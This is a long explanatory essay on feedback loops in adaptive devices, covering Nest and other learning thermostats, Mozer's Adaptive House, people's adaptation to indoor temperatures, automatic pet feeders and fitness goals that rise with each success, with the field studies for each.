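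Enhanced Auto-Schedule also counted a lack of adjustments as satisfaction with the current temperature, but people sometimes leave a thermostat alone because they have forgotten about it. *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, by Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, studied 16 people with ordinary thermostats in late 2011. One woman wrote in her diary that she forgot to turn the heating back up from 64 °F to 70 °F when she came home, and realized only after her husband had remarked on the cold two days in a row. She added that people adapt and can tolerate a wider range of temperatures than they recognize. An algorithm that treated a lack of adjustments as satisfaction would have counted those hours as evidence that she preferred 64 °F.

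According to Google, the older learning models keep separate schedules for heating and cooling, and the first switch from one to the other starts a new week of sensitive learning. A guest who arrives in the first hot week of the year can therefore affect the cooling schedule as much as one who arrived just after installation.

The fourth-generation model of August 2024 starts with a schedule again (Trinh, *9 new things about the Nest Learning Thermostat*, 2024). Owners can customize the schedule during setup, which may avoid some of the resentment that Nest Labs saw in its early trials. Neither Trinh's article nor the setup guide has data on whether people still over-adjust.

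The new model takes more initiative than the old one. According to Google's *Welcome Guide Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, it might find that a tiny change to the night temperature would save energy without affecting comfort. But it also tells the owner more. If a change needs approval, it sends a message such as "Update Comfort temp to 70?", and if not, it sends a notification afterwards. Owners of the 2011 model had to open the schedule and look for changes. Many did so on their phones, but the two oldest generations lost their connection to the apps on October 25, 2025, according to Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)*. Owners can still control them at the wall.

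### Nineteen households in 2012

Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 households in eight US states between February and September 2012. Ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks, noting when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and what they thought of it. They also sent weekly screenshots of the schedule and of the heating and cooling record. Eight of the ten had owned their Nest thermostat for less than three weeks when they started.

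The main user was a man in 18 of the 19 households, and most participants were affluent and keen on technology. Yang and Newman recruited some of them because they had posted publicly about their Nest. The study can show what kinds of problems occur, but not how often.

Most participants liked the thermostat, especially its design and phone app, but they were divided on its learning. Nine people, many of whom kept regular hours or steady temperatures, said it remembered their settings well enough. Eight said it worked badly. Several had expected it to work out a sensible average but found that it only memorized what they did. One owner noticed that a change to 75 °F on a Wednesday afternoon had spread to the other four weekdays. Another refused to let the thermostat learn because he thought his family set extreme temperatures and forgot to change them back.

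A software designer in California was content with his Nest thermostat in February, but by August he was thinking of uninstalling it. He said the family had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked hot weather. The thermostat then behaved as if they would want this every day, and he said he could not train it to make different assumptions.

The thermostat misread the family's behaviour and changed the schedule, but it had not caused that behaviour, so the case meets only half of the test for a feedback loop. A loop could have formed if the family had got used to the cooler house and stopped objecting, but the owner plainly had not. The details rest on his memory, since he gave interviews but kept no diary. Yang and Newman propose letting people flag a change as an exception.

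In the first weeks, an optometrist in Texas found that his thermostat's Auto-Away feature came on while he and his wife were home, so they pressed the thermostat to show they were still there. Later, the feature came on less often than he wanted. He suspected that this was because they had pressed the thermostat too much.

The thermostat's mistake certainly caused the pressing. He only guessed that the pressing then changed Auto-Away, and months later he blamed the thermostat's position on the wall instead. Neither explanation is fully satisfying. A sensor that fails to detect people would explain why Auto-Away came on too readily at first, but it doesn't obviously explain why it came on less readily later.

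If his first guess was right, the loop was biased. People at home can correct a thermostat that wrongly treats the house as empty, but nobody is there to correct it when it wrongly treats an empty house as occupied. All the corrections would therefore push it toward treating the house as occupied, and it would end up cooling an empty house. The loop is plausible, but half of it is undocumented.

A software designer in Minnesota adjusted his new Nest thermostat constantly in the first week because it was fun. The schedule it learned was, in his words, "all over the map". He erased it and started again, making no more than three changes a day.

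This episode meets both parts of the test, at least by his own account, because the thermostat's schedule changed how he used the dial and his new habit determined the next schedule. It was harmless because he had worked out how the thermostat learned and gave it better data. This kind of negative feedback depends on the owner checking and understanding the schedule.

After nine months he reported that the thermostat had stopped learning after he deleted the temporary changes it had stored. He could not explain this and assumed it was his own fault. The thermostat's errors had again prompted him to act, but the deletion's effect on the thermostat is unknown. The thermostat may simply have malfunctioned, or he may by then have entered the whole schedule by hand, and Google says that Auto-Schedule leaves such entries alone. In either case the thermostat was no longer turning his behaviour into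 new settings, so the feedback loop had stopped. On the fourth-generation model, clearing the weekly schedule also erases the learned preferences, and the thermostat starts learning again.

In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away at some point failed to come on while everyone was out, which wasted energy. These failures seem to have been in sensing rather than learning. One woman discovered that Auto-Away had not worked for several days in the hottest week of the summer, so she stopped trusting it and wrote a schedule that prevented cooling during the day.

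People's later inattention to their schedules may matter more than any of these incidents. Yang and colleagues interviewed 15 people from nine of the households again between August and September 2013, 12 to 21 months after installation. Many had not looked at their schedules for six months or more, and the schedules had become static. When asked to check, people in four of the nine households were surprised by what their thermostat was doing.

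One woman said that the Nest knew what temperature the family would like at various times of day. Her husband then found that one of their two Nests had no schedule, although its learning was switched on. Another man's air conditioning had been running on weekends when he was away, because he had never checked or changed the default "Away" temperature of 80 °F. On normal days he set it to 85 °F when the house was empty, so the extra cooling came from the default and not from anything the thermostat had learned wrongly.

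Users' fading attention is the nearest thing in these studies to lock-in. The Nest worked well enough that people stopped adjusting it, and without adjustments, little prompted it to change its schedule. But the novelty of most gadgets wears off, so the Nest's performance may not have been the main reason people stopped. A schedule that stays the same also hasn't drifted, and it isn't necessarily wrong.

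### Simulated savings and measured savings

Energy savings may not show whether learned schedules serve their owners. In a simulation, Nest Labs found that Enhanced Auto-Schedule saved 23.1% for cooling and 19.5% for heating, compared with a thermostat kept constantly at the user's 90th-percentile temperature. In winter, that is close to the warmest temperature the person had chosen. The company ran the algorithm on records of dial turns from real homes in the first four weeks after installation. On the same records, the original Auto-Schedule saved 17.0% for cooling and 13.9% for heating.

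For its simulation, Nest Labs used only data from thermostats whose owners had switched Auto-Schedule off soon after installation. It explained that these owners' dial turns were better evidence of what they wanted, because people who live with a learned schedule are partly responding to it. This choice removed the feedback from the data and gave a cleaner record of preferences, but the simulation therefore leaves out how people would have reacted to the schedules it produced. For example, someone whose bedroom gets colder under a new schedule may turn the heating up, which dial turns recorded before that schedule cannot show.

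The white paper also describes a six-week trial in late summer. Nest Labs told all the participants that they were getting a new version of Auto-Schedule, but gave half of them the old one. Those with the new version adjusted the temperature 8% less often, about 31 times instead of 33, and edited their schedules 31% less often. The company took this as a sign that the schedules fitted better. It did not report energy figures or the number of participants. When asked which version they preferred, 46% of those with the new version chose the new one, as did 36% of those who still had the old one without knowing it.

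Independent trials have produced much smaller savings, or none. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) ran two randomized experiments with a total of 1,385 households in northern and central California. They offered half the households free installation of a Honeywell smart thermostat, and about 73% of those households got one. The other half kept their existing thermostats. They tracked hourly electricity use and daily gas use over 18 months.

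In homes that got the thermostat, electricity use was 0.09% lower than it would otherwise have been, and gas use was 1.70% higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas. The gas result rules out the predicted saving, but the electricity estimate has a margin of error of nearly 4% in each direction, so a saving of 1.3% remains possible.

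These percentages refer to all the electricity or gas a home uses, whereas Nest Labs' refer to heating and cooling alone, which explains part of the gap between them. Another part comes from Nest Labs' comparison with homes kept close to their warmest temperature day and night, since real households with ordinary thermostats do not do this.

Brandon and colleagues examined nearly four million records of thermostat activity from 372 households to find out what had happened to the predicted savings. On average, people's programmed schedules were about as efficient as the US Department of Energy recommends. But people overrode them about 1.7 times a day, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer.

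None of this required a learning error, because the owners programmed the Honeywell's schedule themselves. The thermostat learned only how quickly the house heated and cooled. Suppose an owner schedules 67 °F for the evening, feels cold at eight and turns the heating up to 71 °F until bedtime. The next day the thermostat returns to 67 °F and she turns it up again. The schedule never changes, yet the house is at 71 °F every evening and the planned saving is lost. A learning thermostat would have added 71 °F to the schedule and the overrides would have stopped, with much the same heating bill. Energy use alone does not distinguish the two cases, so the trial is only indirect evidence about feedback loops. It does show how much people's reactions can make results differ from a simulation's predictions.

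The Honeywell also separated temporary changes from lasting ones in a simple way. When an owner's override used less energy than the schedule, the thermostat prompted the owner to choose whether to make it permanent. It did not do this for overrides that used more energy, so any permanent changes it prompted could only save energy.

Households that programmed efficient temperatures, as the engineers had assumed everyone would, used 8 to 19% less gas than the control group but no less electricity. Brandon and colleagues warn against attributing this to the thermostat, because people who choose such settings may differ in other ways. On the 18 days when the utility asked all its customers to conserve power, homes with the new thermostat used 4.0% less electricity.

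Overrides do not always undo the savings from automation. In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) studied 2,133 ecobee thermostats in Ontario, where electricity costs more at certain hours. In August 2019, ecobee invited 1,319 randomly chosen owners to switch on a feature that cools the house before the price rises and lets it warm up while the price is high. The other 814 received no invitation. All had owned their thermostats for at least a year, so the experiment measured the effect of the feature rather than the effect of buying a smart thermostat.

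The feature reduced the air conditioner's running time in the most expensive period, from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m., by about 44 minutes, or 88%. That saved each household 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day. Overriding the feature cancelled that day's savings, but people did so too rarely to have much effect overall.

Blonz and colleagues could partly check whether rare overrides meant people were comfortable, because they kept only thermostats with motion-sensor data. This gave them evidence about comfort that did not depend on anyone touching the thermostat. About two-thirds of households saved energy with no increase in discomfort, measured as the gap between the actual temperature and the household's preferred temperature. The discomfort was concentrated in homes where people were usually in during the day, and even there it was small. But the feature responded to electricity prices, not the owner's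 adjustments, so this trial also provides little evidence about whether learned preferences drift.

The best field evidence of savings from the Nest itself comes from a less rigorous study. Kelsven and Weber, in *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall*, describe a pilot by the Bonneville Power Administration and a local utility, which installed Nests in 176 homes with heat pumps in and around Pasco, Washington. Homes saved an average of 841 kilowatt-hours a year, which was 4% of their total electricity use and 12% of what they used for heating and cooling. The true average could plausibly lie between 337 and 1,345 kilowatt-hours, and savings varied widely from home to home.

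The households had volunteered, and the comparison group was 40 other homes from an earlier efficiency programme. The main estimate used only the 97 Nest homes whose electricity use tracked the weather closely. The installers had also chosen a setting that limits the heat pump's expensive backup heater. Some of the savings may therefore have come from better control of the equipment rather than from learning the owner's habits.

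Unlike the other studies, the pilot also recorded the indoor temperature before the Nest was installed. Kelsven and Weber had usable data from eight homes, most with only two to four weeks of earlier readings. In one home, the heating had been set between 73 and 76 °F by day, in no apparent pattern, and between 68 and 70 °F at night. Little changed for ten days after installation. Then the settings became regular, at 75 °F by day and 71 °F by night. The nights were now warmer than before, but the measurements cannot show whether this was upward drift or a deliberate choice. Across the eight homes there was no general drift towards warmth. The average temperature fell in six and rose in two, and the overall drop of about half a degree was not statistically significant. The heat pump ran less in all eight, even in the homes that had become warmer.

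A few months of data from eight homes cannot settle a question about slow change. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (Méndez, Meier and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer period, with data from 1,263 ecobee thermostats in California between 2017 and 2025. The study was observational and did not estimate savings. The largest group, 63.4% of the sample, used only the three schedules that came with the thermostat. Their set temperatures showed no drift from year to year and did not change noticeably even in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home.

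Méndez and colleagues say their data cannot show whether these people were satisfied or found the thermostat too much trouble to change. Since they seem to have set their schedules once and left them, the result does not show that learned schedules are stable. It does suggest that if a thermostat learned a tolerable but wrong temperature, many households might leave it for years.

In the same data, the indoor temperature did change in a small group of 28 homes that relied mostly on heating and had customized their schedules. It fell gradually from about 70 °F in 2017 to 67 or 68 °F by 2023–2025. The researchers suggest that these households were adapting their habits to the cold season, but cannot establish the cause. People's preferences and routines can evidently change on their own enough to move the temperature by a few degrees over several years, so a similar change in a learned schedule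 would not by itself show that the thermostat had caused it.

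## Devices that train the people and animals they serve

In the 1990s Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, lived in a house that learned his habits, and he reported that it also changed them. The building, a 1905 schoolhouse near Boulder, became known as the Adaptive House. Its software, ACHE ("adaptive control of home environments"), ran the heating, hot water, fans and 22 banks of lights.

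Mozer, in *The Neural Network House*, gives ACHE two objectives: to anticipate what the inhabitants want and to save energy. Either would be easy alone, since ACHE could hold the house at 70 °F all day or switch everything off. To pursue both, he expressed them in dollars and had ACHE minimize the long-run average of

d(xₜ) + e(uₜ).

Here e(uₜ) is the cost of the energy that decision *u* uses at time *t*, and d(xₜ) is the cost of the inhabitant's discomfort in state *x*, the conditions in the house at that time. ACHE used overrides as its proxy for discomfort. In a later book chapter on the project, Mozer gives the lighting costs as $0.072 per kilowatt-hour of electricity and $0.01 for each light a person had to adjust.

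### What a complaint costs

The first time somebody entered a room, ACHE left the light off because it initially assumed that people had no preference. If the person switched the light on, ACHE recorded a discomfort penalty for darkness and chose the lowest brightness on the next visit. If the person turned that up, the following visit started brighter. Within three or four visits, ACHE found the dimmest light the person would accept. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and keeps a running estimate of the penalty for each one.

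ACHE then kept experimenting by choosing, 5% of the time, a dimmer setting than the one it currently rated best. Mozer calls this "testing" the inhabitant. If nobody objected, ACHE lowered its estimate of the dimmer setting's cost, and eventually that setting became the usual one. ACHE never tested brighter settings, so the inhabitant had to make the room brighter.

The two prices determine how much annoyance a saving is worth. A 100-watt lamp uses 0.72 cents of electricity an hour, so it can stay on for about 1.4 hours before it costs more than one complaint. A ten-minute visit to the bathroom with the light fully on uses only 0.12 cents, so one complaint costs as much as about eight visits. At these prices, ACHE has little incentive to risk a complaint to save electricity there.

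On long evenings, the dimmer light is cheaper at the same prices. Suppose a woman reads for three hours under a 100-watt lamp and wants it at full brightness, which costs 2.16 cents. A setting that uses a fifth less electricity saves 0.43 cents if she accepts it. If she turns the lamp up straight away, ACHE loses the saving and incurs a cost of one cent. The dimmer setting is cheaper on average as long as she objects on fewer than 30% of evenings, so ACHE could settle on a brightness that she corrects one evening in four. For the ten-minute visit, the limit is about 2%.

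These figures are calculated from the prices, not measured in the house. The price of a complaint doesn't matter if the reader never touches the switch, because any saving is then worth having, whether a complaint costs a cent or a dollar. The lamp would get dimmer with each test until it reached its lowest setting or she objected.

### A schedule that suited the house

The lighting controller's designers assumed that its decisions did not affect the inhabitant's activities. Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier made a similar assumption about heating in *The Neurothermostat*. Their controller planned two hours ahead and treated the chance that somebody was home as independent of the indoor temperature. This saved a great deal of computation, because the program did not have to predict people's movements separately for every possible sequence of furnace decisions. The assumption is also reasonable over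 two hours, since few people go out because a room is a degree too cool.

Yet Mozer reported in the later chapter that he had made his schedule more regular to suit the house. He did so because he knew the house was predicting when he would come home, not because of the temperature of any room. The assumption could therefore hold for each two-hour plan and still fail over a winter.

A more regular inhabitant is easier to predict. Mozer and his colleagues simulated an occupant whose schedule they made more or less regular, and compared their predictor with a baseline that assumed the house would stay occupied or empty, whichever it currently was. The predictor's squared error was 2% of the baseline's when the schedule was perfectly regular and 74% when it was very irregular. The combined cost of energy and discomfort also tended to rise with irregularity. If a house makes its owner keep steadier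 hours, its results will improve, and an engineer who looks only at those results could conclude that the software had learned the owner's habits better.

The simulations could not reveal such an effect. Mozer and colleagues also tested the controller on eight months of real records of when the house's only resident was home. With discomfort priced at the lower of two rates, the controller cost $6.77 a day, compared with $7.85 for a constant temperature and $8.12 for an ordinary timed thermostat. But because the records were fixed, the simulated furnace could not affect when the resident came and went.

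By Mozer's account, the house changed his routine and also learned from it, which meets both parts of the test for a feedback loop. The evidence is one man's recollection of a system he had designed, though he was unusually well placed to notice what it was doing. It shows that such a loop can happen to a well-informed person, but not how often it happens to others or how much his hours changed.

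Mozer regards this mutual training as a virtue, and there is a good case for that view. The inhabitant comes home to a warm house that wastes less heat, and many people would like steadier hours anyway. He also understood the arrangement and could ignore it whenever he wanted.

ACHE's costs leave out whatever the inhabitant gives up. *The Neurothermostat* values an hour of the occupant's time at $28 when it converts discomfort into lost productivity. At that rate, an hour of work lost by leaving early to be home on time is worth about four days of the controller's total cost. If he was glad of a reason to leave the office, he lost nothing and benefited from the regular schedule. The sensors would record the same arrival time in both cases, so only the inhabitant has the facts needed to judge whether the training was a virtue. Mozer's approval carries less weight for a spouse or lodger who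 never agreed to live by the house's schedule.

Researchers have since tested similar controllers in occupied homes, though seldom for long. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a one-month trial of a reinforcement-learning controller in a house with a heat pump in West Lafayette, Indiana. The controller used 22% less energy than the existing one, with modestly more discomfort. The trial was too short to find out whether the occupants would have got used to the discomfort or rearranged their days around it.

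### Silence as evidence

If a controller like ACHE dims a reading lamp by a fifth and nobody touches the switch for a month, its records of the lamp don't show why. The reader may not have noticed any difference, or she may find the page hard to see but have grown tired of correcting the lamp long ago and now read in the kitchen.

The reader's silence is strong evidence that she likes the light only if she would probably have objected otherwise. Suppose someone who disliked the light would object on one evening in ten, independently each time. The chance of thirty silent evenings in a row would then be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a silent month would be fairly good evidence that the reader was content. But people do not decide afresh every evening. If she decided in the first week that using the switch was too much trouble, the later evenings only repeat that decision. A program that counts all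 thirty evenings as separate evidence becomes more confident without gaining new information.

Another possibility is that she really has come to like the dimmer light. Her silence would then indicate contentment, but the device would have helped produce it. Counting overrides cannot distinguish this contentment from indifference or resignation, and each would call for a different response from a designer.

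Nest's Seasonal Savings feature makes a series of small changes to a household's thermostat schedule over two or three weeks, towards cooler settings in winter and warmer ones in summer. It changes the night temperature first and by the most, then the morning and evening temperatures by less. If someone turns the dial during this period, the thermostat learns from the adjustment and sometimes slows or stops the changes.

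Nest Labs' white paper *Seasonal Savings* (2013) reports a trial of the feature with beta testers that March, completed on 368 thermostats. The average scheduled temperature fell by 1.74 °F on the 262 thermostats that nobody adjusted while the feature was changing a setting, but by only 0.97 °F on the other 106. The people who made adjustments had kept their homes very slightly cooler than the rest before the trial, but their schedules were about 0.6 °F warmer than the others' afterwards. The feature had thus separated households by how they responded to it, and their willingness to adjust the thermostat may have mattered as much as the temperature they preferred.

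The largest cuts also came at night, when people are asleep and an unchanged setting is the weakest evidence that they are comfortable. On the untouched thermostats, the lowest temperature in the schedule fell from 63.5 to 60.7 °F on average, while the highest fell by about 1 °F. People under blankets probably mind a cold room less, so it is sensible to start with the night. But someone who sleeps badly in a cold bedroom may not connect the two or get up to change the setting.

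Nest Labs surveyed people who had completed its trial. Of the 183 who answered, 9% said they were less comfortable with the new schedule, and 80% said they had decided to keep it. However, they were the company's own volunteers, and half of those who completed the trial did not answer.

A larger, more independent test gave a less favourable picture of comfort. For Energy Trust of Oregon's *Nest Thermostat Seasonal Savings Pilot Evaluation* (2017), consultants checked an experiment in which Nest randomly chose which thermostat owners to consider inviting. In the winter of 2016–17, owners switched the feature on for 6,716 thermostats. Their average setting fell by 0.69 °F and their heating ran 4.75% less. The difference from the control group showed no sign of shrinking by the end of May.

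Fewer than 5% of participants dropped out, counting those who restored their old schedule by hand, but dissatisfaction was more common in the consultants' survey. Of the 194 winter respondents who remembered switching the feature on, about a third said it had made their home less comfortable, and 58% had overridden at least some of its changes.

The survey gives a rough idea of what silence meant. About 80 of those 194 people said they had left the settings alone. Of these, 58 had not noticed any change in temperature, which is how the feature is supposed to work. The remaining 23 or so had noticed and done nothing. The evaluation does not report how many of them disliked the change, and those who were content with it would look the same as those who were resigned to it.

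Only 4.8% of the participants Nest emailed responded to the survey, which is a serious weakness because uncomfortable people may have been more likely to answer. If everyone who ignored the email was perfectly comfortable, little more than 1% of participants would have been dissatisfied. That is unlikely, but so is the assumption that the respondents were typical. The safest conclusion is that a good deal of the discomfort among people who answered was not reflected in the drop-out rate.

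Seasonal Savings could also act as a ratchet. The thermostat keeps the new settings for the following winter unless somebody changes them, and Google now offers the feature again at the start of every heating and cooling season. Each round can therefore begin where the last one ended. If every winter lowered the schedule by another 0.69 °F and nobody raised it again, the total drop after five winters would be about 3.5 °F.

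Nobody has published evidence that this happens. Energy Trust of Oregon said that it did not know whether the changes lasted into later seasons. Google Nest (2024) provides some indirect evidence that the changes do not steadily accumulate. The thermostats' scores on a US government measure of efficiency stayed roughly level from 2016 to 2023, and the heating score ended 0.9% lower. If settings had become more frugal every year in millions of homes, the scores would probably have risen. But fewer than half of Nest customers take part in any given season, and the scores also vary for other reasons, so settings in some homes could easily have become more frugal each year without a noticeable effect on the scores.

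It has also become harder to find out, because the feature has been open to every customer since 2020 and Google Nest acknowledges that full-season trials with a randomized control group are no longer an option. The same white paper pools 57 earlier deployments, most of them randomized trials, covering 1.9 million thermostats in total. It reports average savings of 4.1% for heating and 3.3% for cooling. Google Nest says the feature can stop or reverse its changes if it detects "signs of discomfort from user dial turns".

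Other companies have adopted the idea. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Uniform Methods Project Smart Thermostats* describes programmes of small, automatic changes, which customers can choose to join, as a standard offering from many manufacturers. In one later trial, evaluators estimated comfort from opt-out rates and the earlier surveys about Seasonal Savings rather than asking the trial's customers, according to Energy Trust of Oregon's *Resideo Thermostat Optimization Pilot Evaluation Report*.

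### How people get used to a temperature

Whether a device like this can change what people want depends on how far and how fast they adapt to the temperatures around them. A heating policy in China is close to a natural experiment on this. Since the 1950s, the government has provided district heating in cities north of the Huai River but not in those to the south. In winter, homes in northern cities such as Beijing and Harbin are typically 19 to 24 °C, while homes in southern cities such as Shanghai and Chongqing are often 8 to 14 °C.

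Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Indoor climate experience, migration, and thermal comfort expectation in buildings*, surveyed 4,411 people, most of them in their twenties, over two winters. Some had always lived on one side of the river, and others had moved across it. Of the lifelong northerners, 71% rated their region's indoor winter climate as comfortable, compared with 60% of lifelong southerners, whose homes were roughly ten degrees colder.

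People who had moved north adapted much faster than people who had moved south. Only 30% of northerners who had been in the south for less than a year were comfortable. The share was higher among those who had stayed longer, and reached 59% among those who had been there for more than four years, about the same as for lifelong southerners. Among southerners who had moved north, between 73% and 83% were comfortable, however long ago they had arrived.

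Luo and colleagues calculated a "demand factor" to measure expectations separately from temperature. For each group, they added up the shares of people who were uncomfortable at each level of sensation, from "cold" to "hot", and divided the total by the same sum for all respondents. A value above 1 means that a group is harder to please than average when it feels equally cold or warm. Lifelong northerners scored 1.13 and lifelong southerners 0.80. Southerners who moved north became about as demanding as northerners within a year, while northerners who moved south took more than four years to approach the southern level.

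The size of that gap is less certain than its direction. The calculation gives every level of sensation equal weight, but few southerners felt hot indoors in winter, so their two hottest categories together contain only 17 votes. Leaving those categories out for everyone raises the southern score from 0.80 to about 0.91.

The study also compared different people at different times after a move, rather than following the same people over the years. Northerners who hated the southern cold may have left, which would make those who stayed look better adapted than they were. And people who had moved rated their old homes from memory. Still, the difference between four years and less than one is large and agrees with the common experience that people get used to comfort more easily than to its absence.

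The asymmetry means that people should resist a learning thermostat's drift towards warmth less than its drift towards cold. They soon get used to a schedule that creeps upwards and may then object to going back, while one that creeps downwards should leave them uncomfortable for longer, whether or not they turn the dial. The comparison is limited because a move across the Huai River changes the indoor temperature by about ten degrees Celsius, and Seasonal Savings changed it by less than half a degree. People may adapt to such a small change in days, if they notice it.

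Some studies come closer than comfort ratings to showing which temperature people would choose. Researchers often study the neutral temperature, at which people feel neither warm nor cool. Wang (2016) found that in heated homes it rose over the winter as the indoor air got warmer, while residents wore less and opened windows. Luo and colleagues cite research in a new student hall in Britain, where residents from warm climates kept their rooms 2.3 °C warmer than residents from cool climates did. *Influence of long-term thermal history on thermal comfort* found that among 1,225 students who had lived in Britain for less than three years, past climate also affected which temperatures they preferred.

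*A Systematic Review on the Studies of Thermal Comfort* lists two results that allow a rough estimate of the strength of adaptation. In a winter study in Hunan, in southern China, the average indoor temperature was 12.1 °C and the temperature that felt neutral was 14.0 °C. In centrally heated homes in Beijing, the figures were 21.3 and 20.7 °C. The indoor temperatures differed by 9.2 degrees and the neutral temperatures by 6.7, or about 0.7 of a degree for each degree indoors. That is strong adaptation, but below the value of 1 at which the setting in the earlier thermostat example ran away. Hunan's residents would have liked their rooms a little warmer and Beijing's a little cooler. A straight line through the two results puts the balance point, where the indoor and neutral temperatures are equal, at about 19 °C.

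This evidence comes from only two studies of different people in different cities, and neither involved a thermostat that learned from its users. Much of the difference may come from clothing, since the Hunan residents wore more than twice as much insulation. The cause hardly matters for a feedback loop, because people leave the thermostat setting alone either way. But expectations formed over four years may take as long to change back, while clothing can be changed at any time.

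### Food that comes on a timer

An adaptive feeder has to rely entirely on the animal's behaviour, because a pet cannot override the feeder or answer questions. Feeding partly shapes that behaviour. Psychologists call a consequence a reinforcement if it makes the behaviour it follows more frequent, and food is the standard example. If a cat paws at a feeder and food drops out, the cat is likely to paw again.

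In 1948 the American psychologist B. F. Skinner published an experiment suggesting that food could have this effect even if the animal had done nothing to earn it. He put hungry pigeons in a cage where a hopper offered food for a few seconds at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight developed distinct habits. One turned anticlockwise between meals, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and others swung their heads like a pendulum.

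Skinner attributed this to a feedback loop in the pigeon's behavior. The bird happened to be turning when food arrived, so it turned more often, which made it more likely to be turning when food next arrived. Turning had no effect on when the food came, but each meal seemed to confirm that it did. He compared the result to human superstition.

John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and published a different interpretation in 1971. They recorded what the birds did throughout the interval between meals, not just the habit that stood out. Early in the interval, the pigeons did various things they called interim activities, such as turning or moving along a wall. As the next meal approached, the birds switched to what the researchers called a terminal response, which was usually pecking and was much the same from bird to bird.

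Accidental reinforcement cannot easily explain that pattern. If chance had selected the habits, the birds should have differed most in what they did just before food arrived, because food followed that behaviour. Pecking also replaced other activities that had coincided with food in the early sessions. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that regular feeding brings out behaviour the species is already disposed to show around food, and that the timing of the meals determines when each kind appears.

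On Skinner's view, a feeder on a timer would give each pet its own odd habit, which a sensor would have trouble interpreting, whereas on the later view it produces orderly food-seeking just before every meal. Suppose a feeder has served breakfast at six for a month and then switches to a mode in which a motion sensor detects when the cat wants food. The cat comes to the bowl shortly before six, so the feeder treats six as the time the cat gets hungry, even though the owner may have chosen that time arbitrarily. If the feeder also dispenses food whenever the cat appears, it rewards each visit. The cat is then likely to visit more often, which the software could interpret as a growing appetite.

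### Portions set by what was eaten

Simple arithmetic shows how a feeder could learn the wrong amount. Suppose a cat keeps a healthy weight on 50 grams of dry food a day but will eat up to 70 grams if it is there. The feeder weighs the bowl every night. If the bowl is empty, it raises the next day's portion by 5%, and if food is left, it cuts the portion to the amount the cat ate.

The cat finishes its 50 grams, so the feeder increases the next portion to 52.5 grams, and then to 55.1. After seven increases the portion is just over 70 grams and the cat finally leaves a little. From then on the portion moves between 70 and 73.5 grams, and the cat eats 70 grams a day, 40% more than it needs. The cat overeats because the feeder uses its appetite, which it estimates almost perfectly, as a proxy for need. The loop runs away only if larger meals also increase the cat's appetite.

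A more cautious rule fails in the opposite direction. Suppose the feeder serves whatever the cat ate the day before. One day the cat is unwell and eats 30 grams, so the feeder serves 30 grams the next day. The cat has recovered and would eat 50, but the bowl holds only 30. The scale records 30 grams eaten, and the feeder serves 30 grams again. The portion stays at 30 grams from then on, and the data match the feeder's estimate every night.

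Both rules fail because an empty bowl is ambiguous. Leftovers show roughly how much the animal wanted, but an empty bowl shows only that it wanted at least the amount served. The first rule always treats an empty bowl as a sign of hunger, while the second always treats it as a sign of satisfaction. In a home with two cats, the scale may not even show which of them ate.

These rules are hypothetical, and most feeders on sale seem to avoid them by not learning portions. The owner of Petlibro's Granary 2 could still overfeed a greedy cat by setting the daily limit too high, but the feeder wouldn't raise that limit however quickly the cat emptied the bowl.

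The best-known failures of automatic feeders were service outages, not feedback loops in which a feeder learned from an animal's behaviour to serve less. Petnet, an American company, sold feeders that depended on its internet service. A server failure disrupted some of them in 2016, and some owners reported missed meals during an outage that lasted about a week in February 2020.

There appears to be no documented case of a home feeder learning to overfeed a pet, and no published trial appears to have tracked a feeder's portions and an animal's appetite together for long enough to find one. Researchers would need to weigh the animal as well as the bowl, because a growing kitten and a cat that is slowly getting fat can both empty the bowl every night.

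## Fitness targets that rise with each success

The feeder that raised a cat's portion whenever the bowl was empty was using a ratchet, a rule that moves a target up after each success and lowers it only after failure, if at all. Exercise goals can follow the same rule. In a simple version, a watch sets a new goal every week. If the user met the last one, then

next goal = recent average × (1 + r),

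where *r* is the size of the increase. Suppose r is 5%, and a woman with a goal of 6,000 steps a day always walks exactly as far as the watch asks. Her average then equals her goal, so each goal is 1.05 times the last. It reaches about 9,800 steps after ten weeks, 21,300 after half a year and 75,900 after a year. At the walking speed assumed by Liu, Bijmolt and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Step Goal Personalization Strategies on Physical Activity*, the last figure means about nine and a half hours on foot every day.

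A smaller increase only postpones the failure, because the loop gain is 1 + r, which is always above 1. If she can manage at most 12,000 steps a day, a 5% rise puts the goal out of reach at the fifteenth increase and a 2% rise at the thirty-sixth. If she exceeds the goal, her average goes up and she reaches her limit sooner.

The fifteenth increase raises the goal to 12,474 steps, but she walks 12,000. If the watch changes the goal only after a success, she will miss it every week from then on. If the watch cuts the goal by 10% after each miss, she will miss it about one week in three. A ceiling of 10,000 steps would have stopped the climb at the eleventh increase, and she would never have missed a goal.

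Researchers have used a similar rule with patients. *The adaptive physical activity programme in stroke (TAPAS)* (Rocliffe, Whiston and colleagues, 2025) describes a 12-week programme in which each weekly goal was the previous week's average plus 5%. Someone who met every goal exactly would have finished with a goal about 80% above their starting level. The goal came down after a bad week, because it was based on the person's average whether or not they had met the previous goal. But it was always 5% above that average, so anyone already at their limit would have missed it every week.

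### Ten weeks of accepted goals

The best-known test of a commercial goal-setting rule is Cult of Mac's *Why it's impossible to keep up with the Apple Watch Activity app*. Its writer, Graham Bower, spent ten weeks accepting every new Move goal his watch suggested. The Move goal is a daily target for active calories, the calories burned by moving.

Bower entered his age, sex, weight and activity level, and the watch suggested a goal of burning 950 calories a day. He ran daily and often went to the gym, so he found this too easy. The watch raised the goal by 300 calories, then by another 130 a couple of weeks later. It eventually reached 1,840, nearly double the original, and he could no longer keep up. In the tenth week the watch suggested 1,660.

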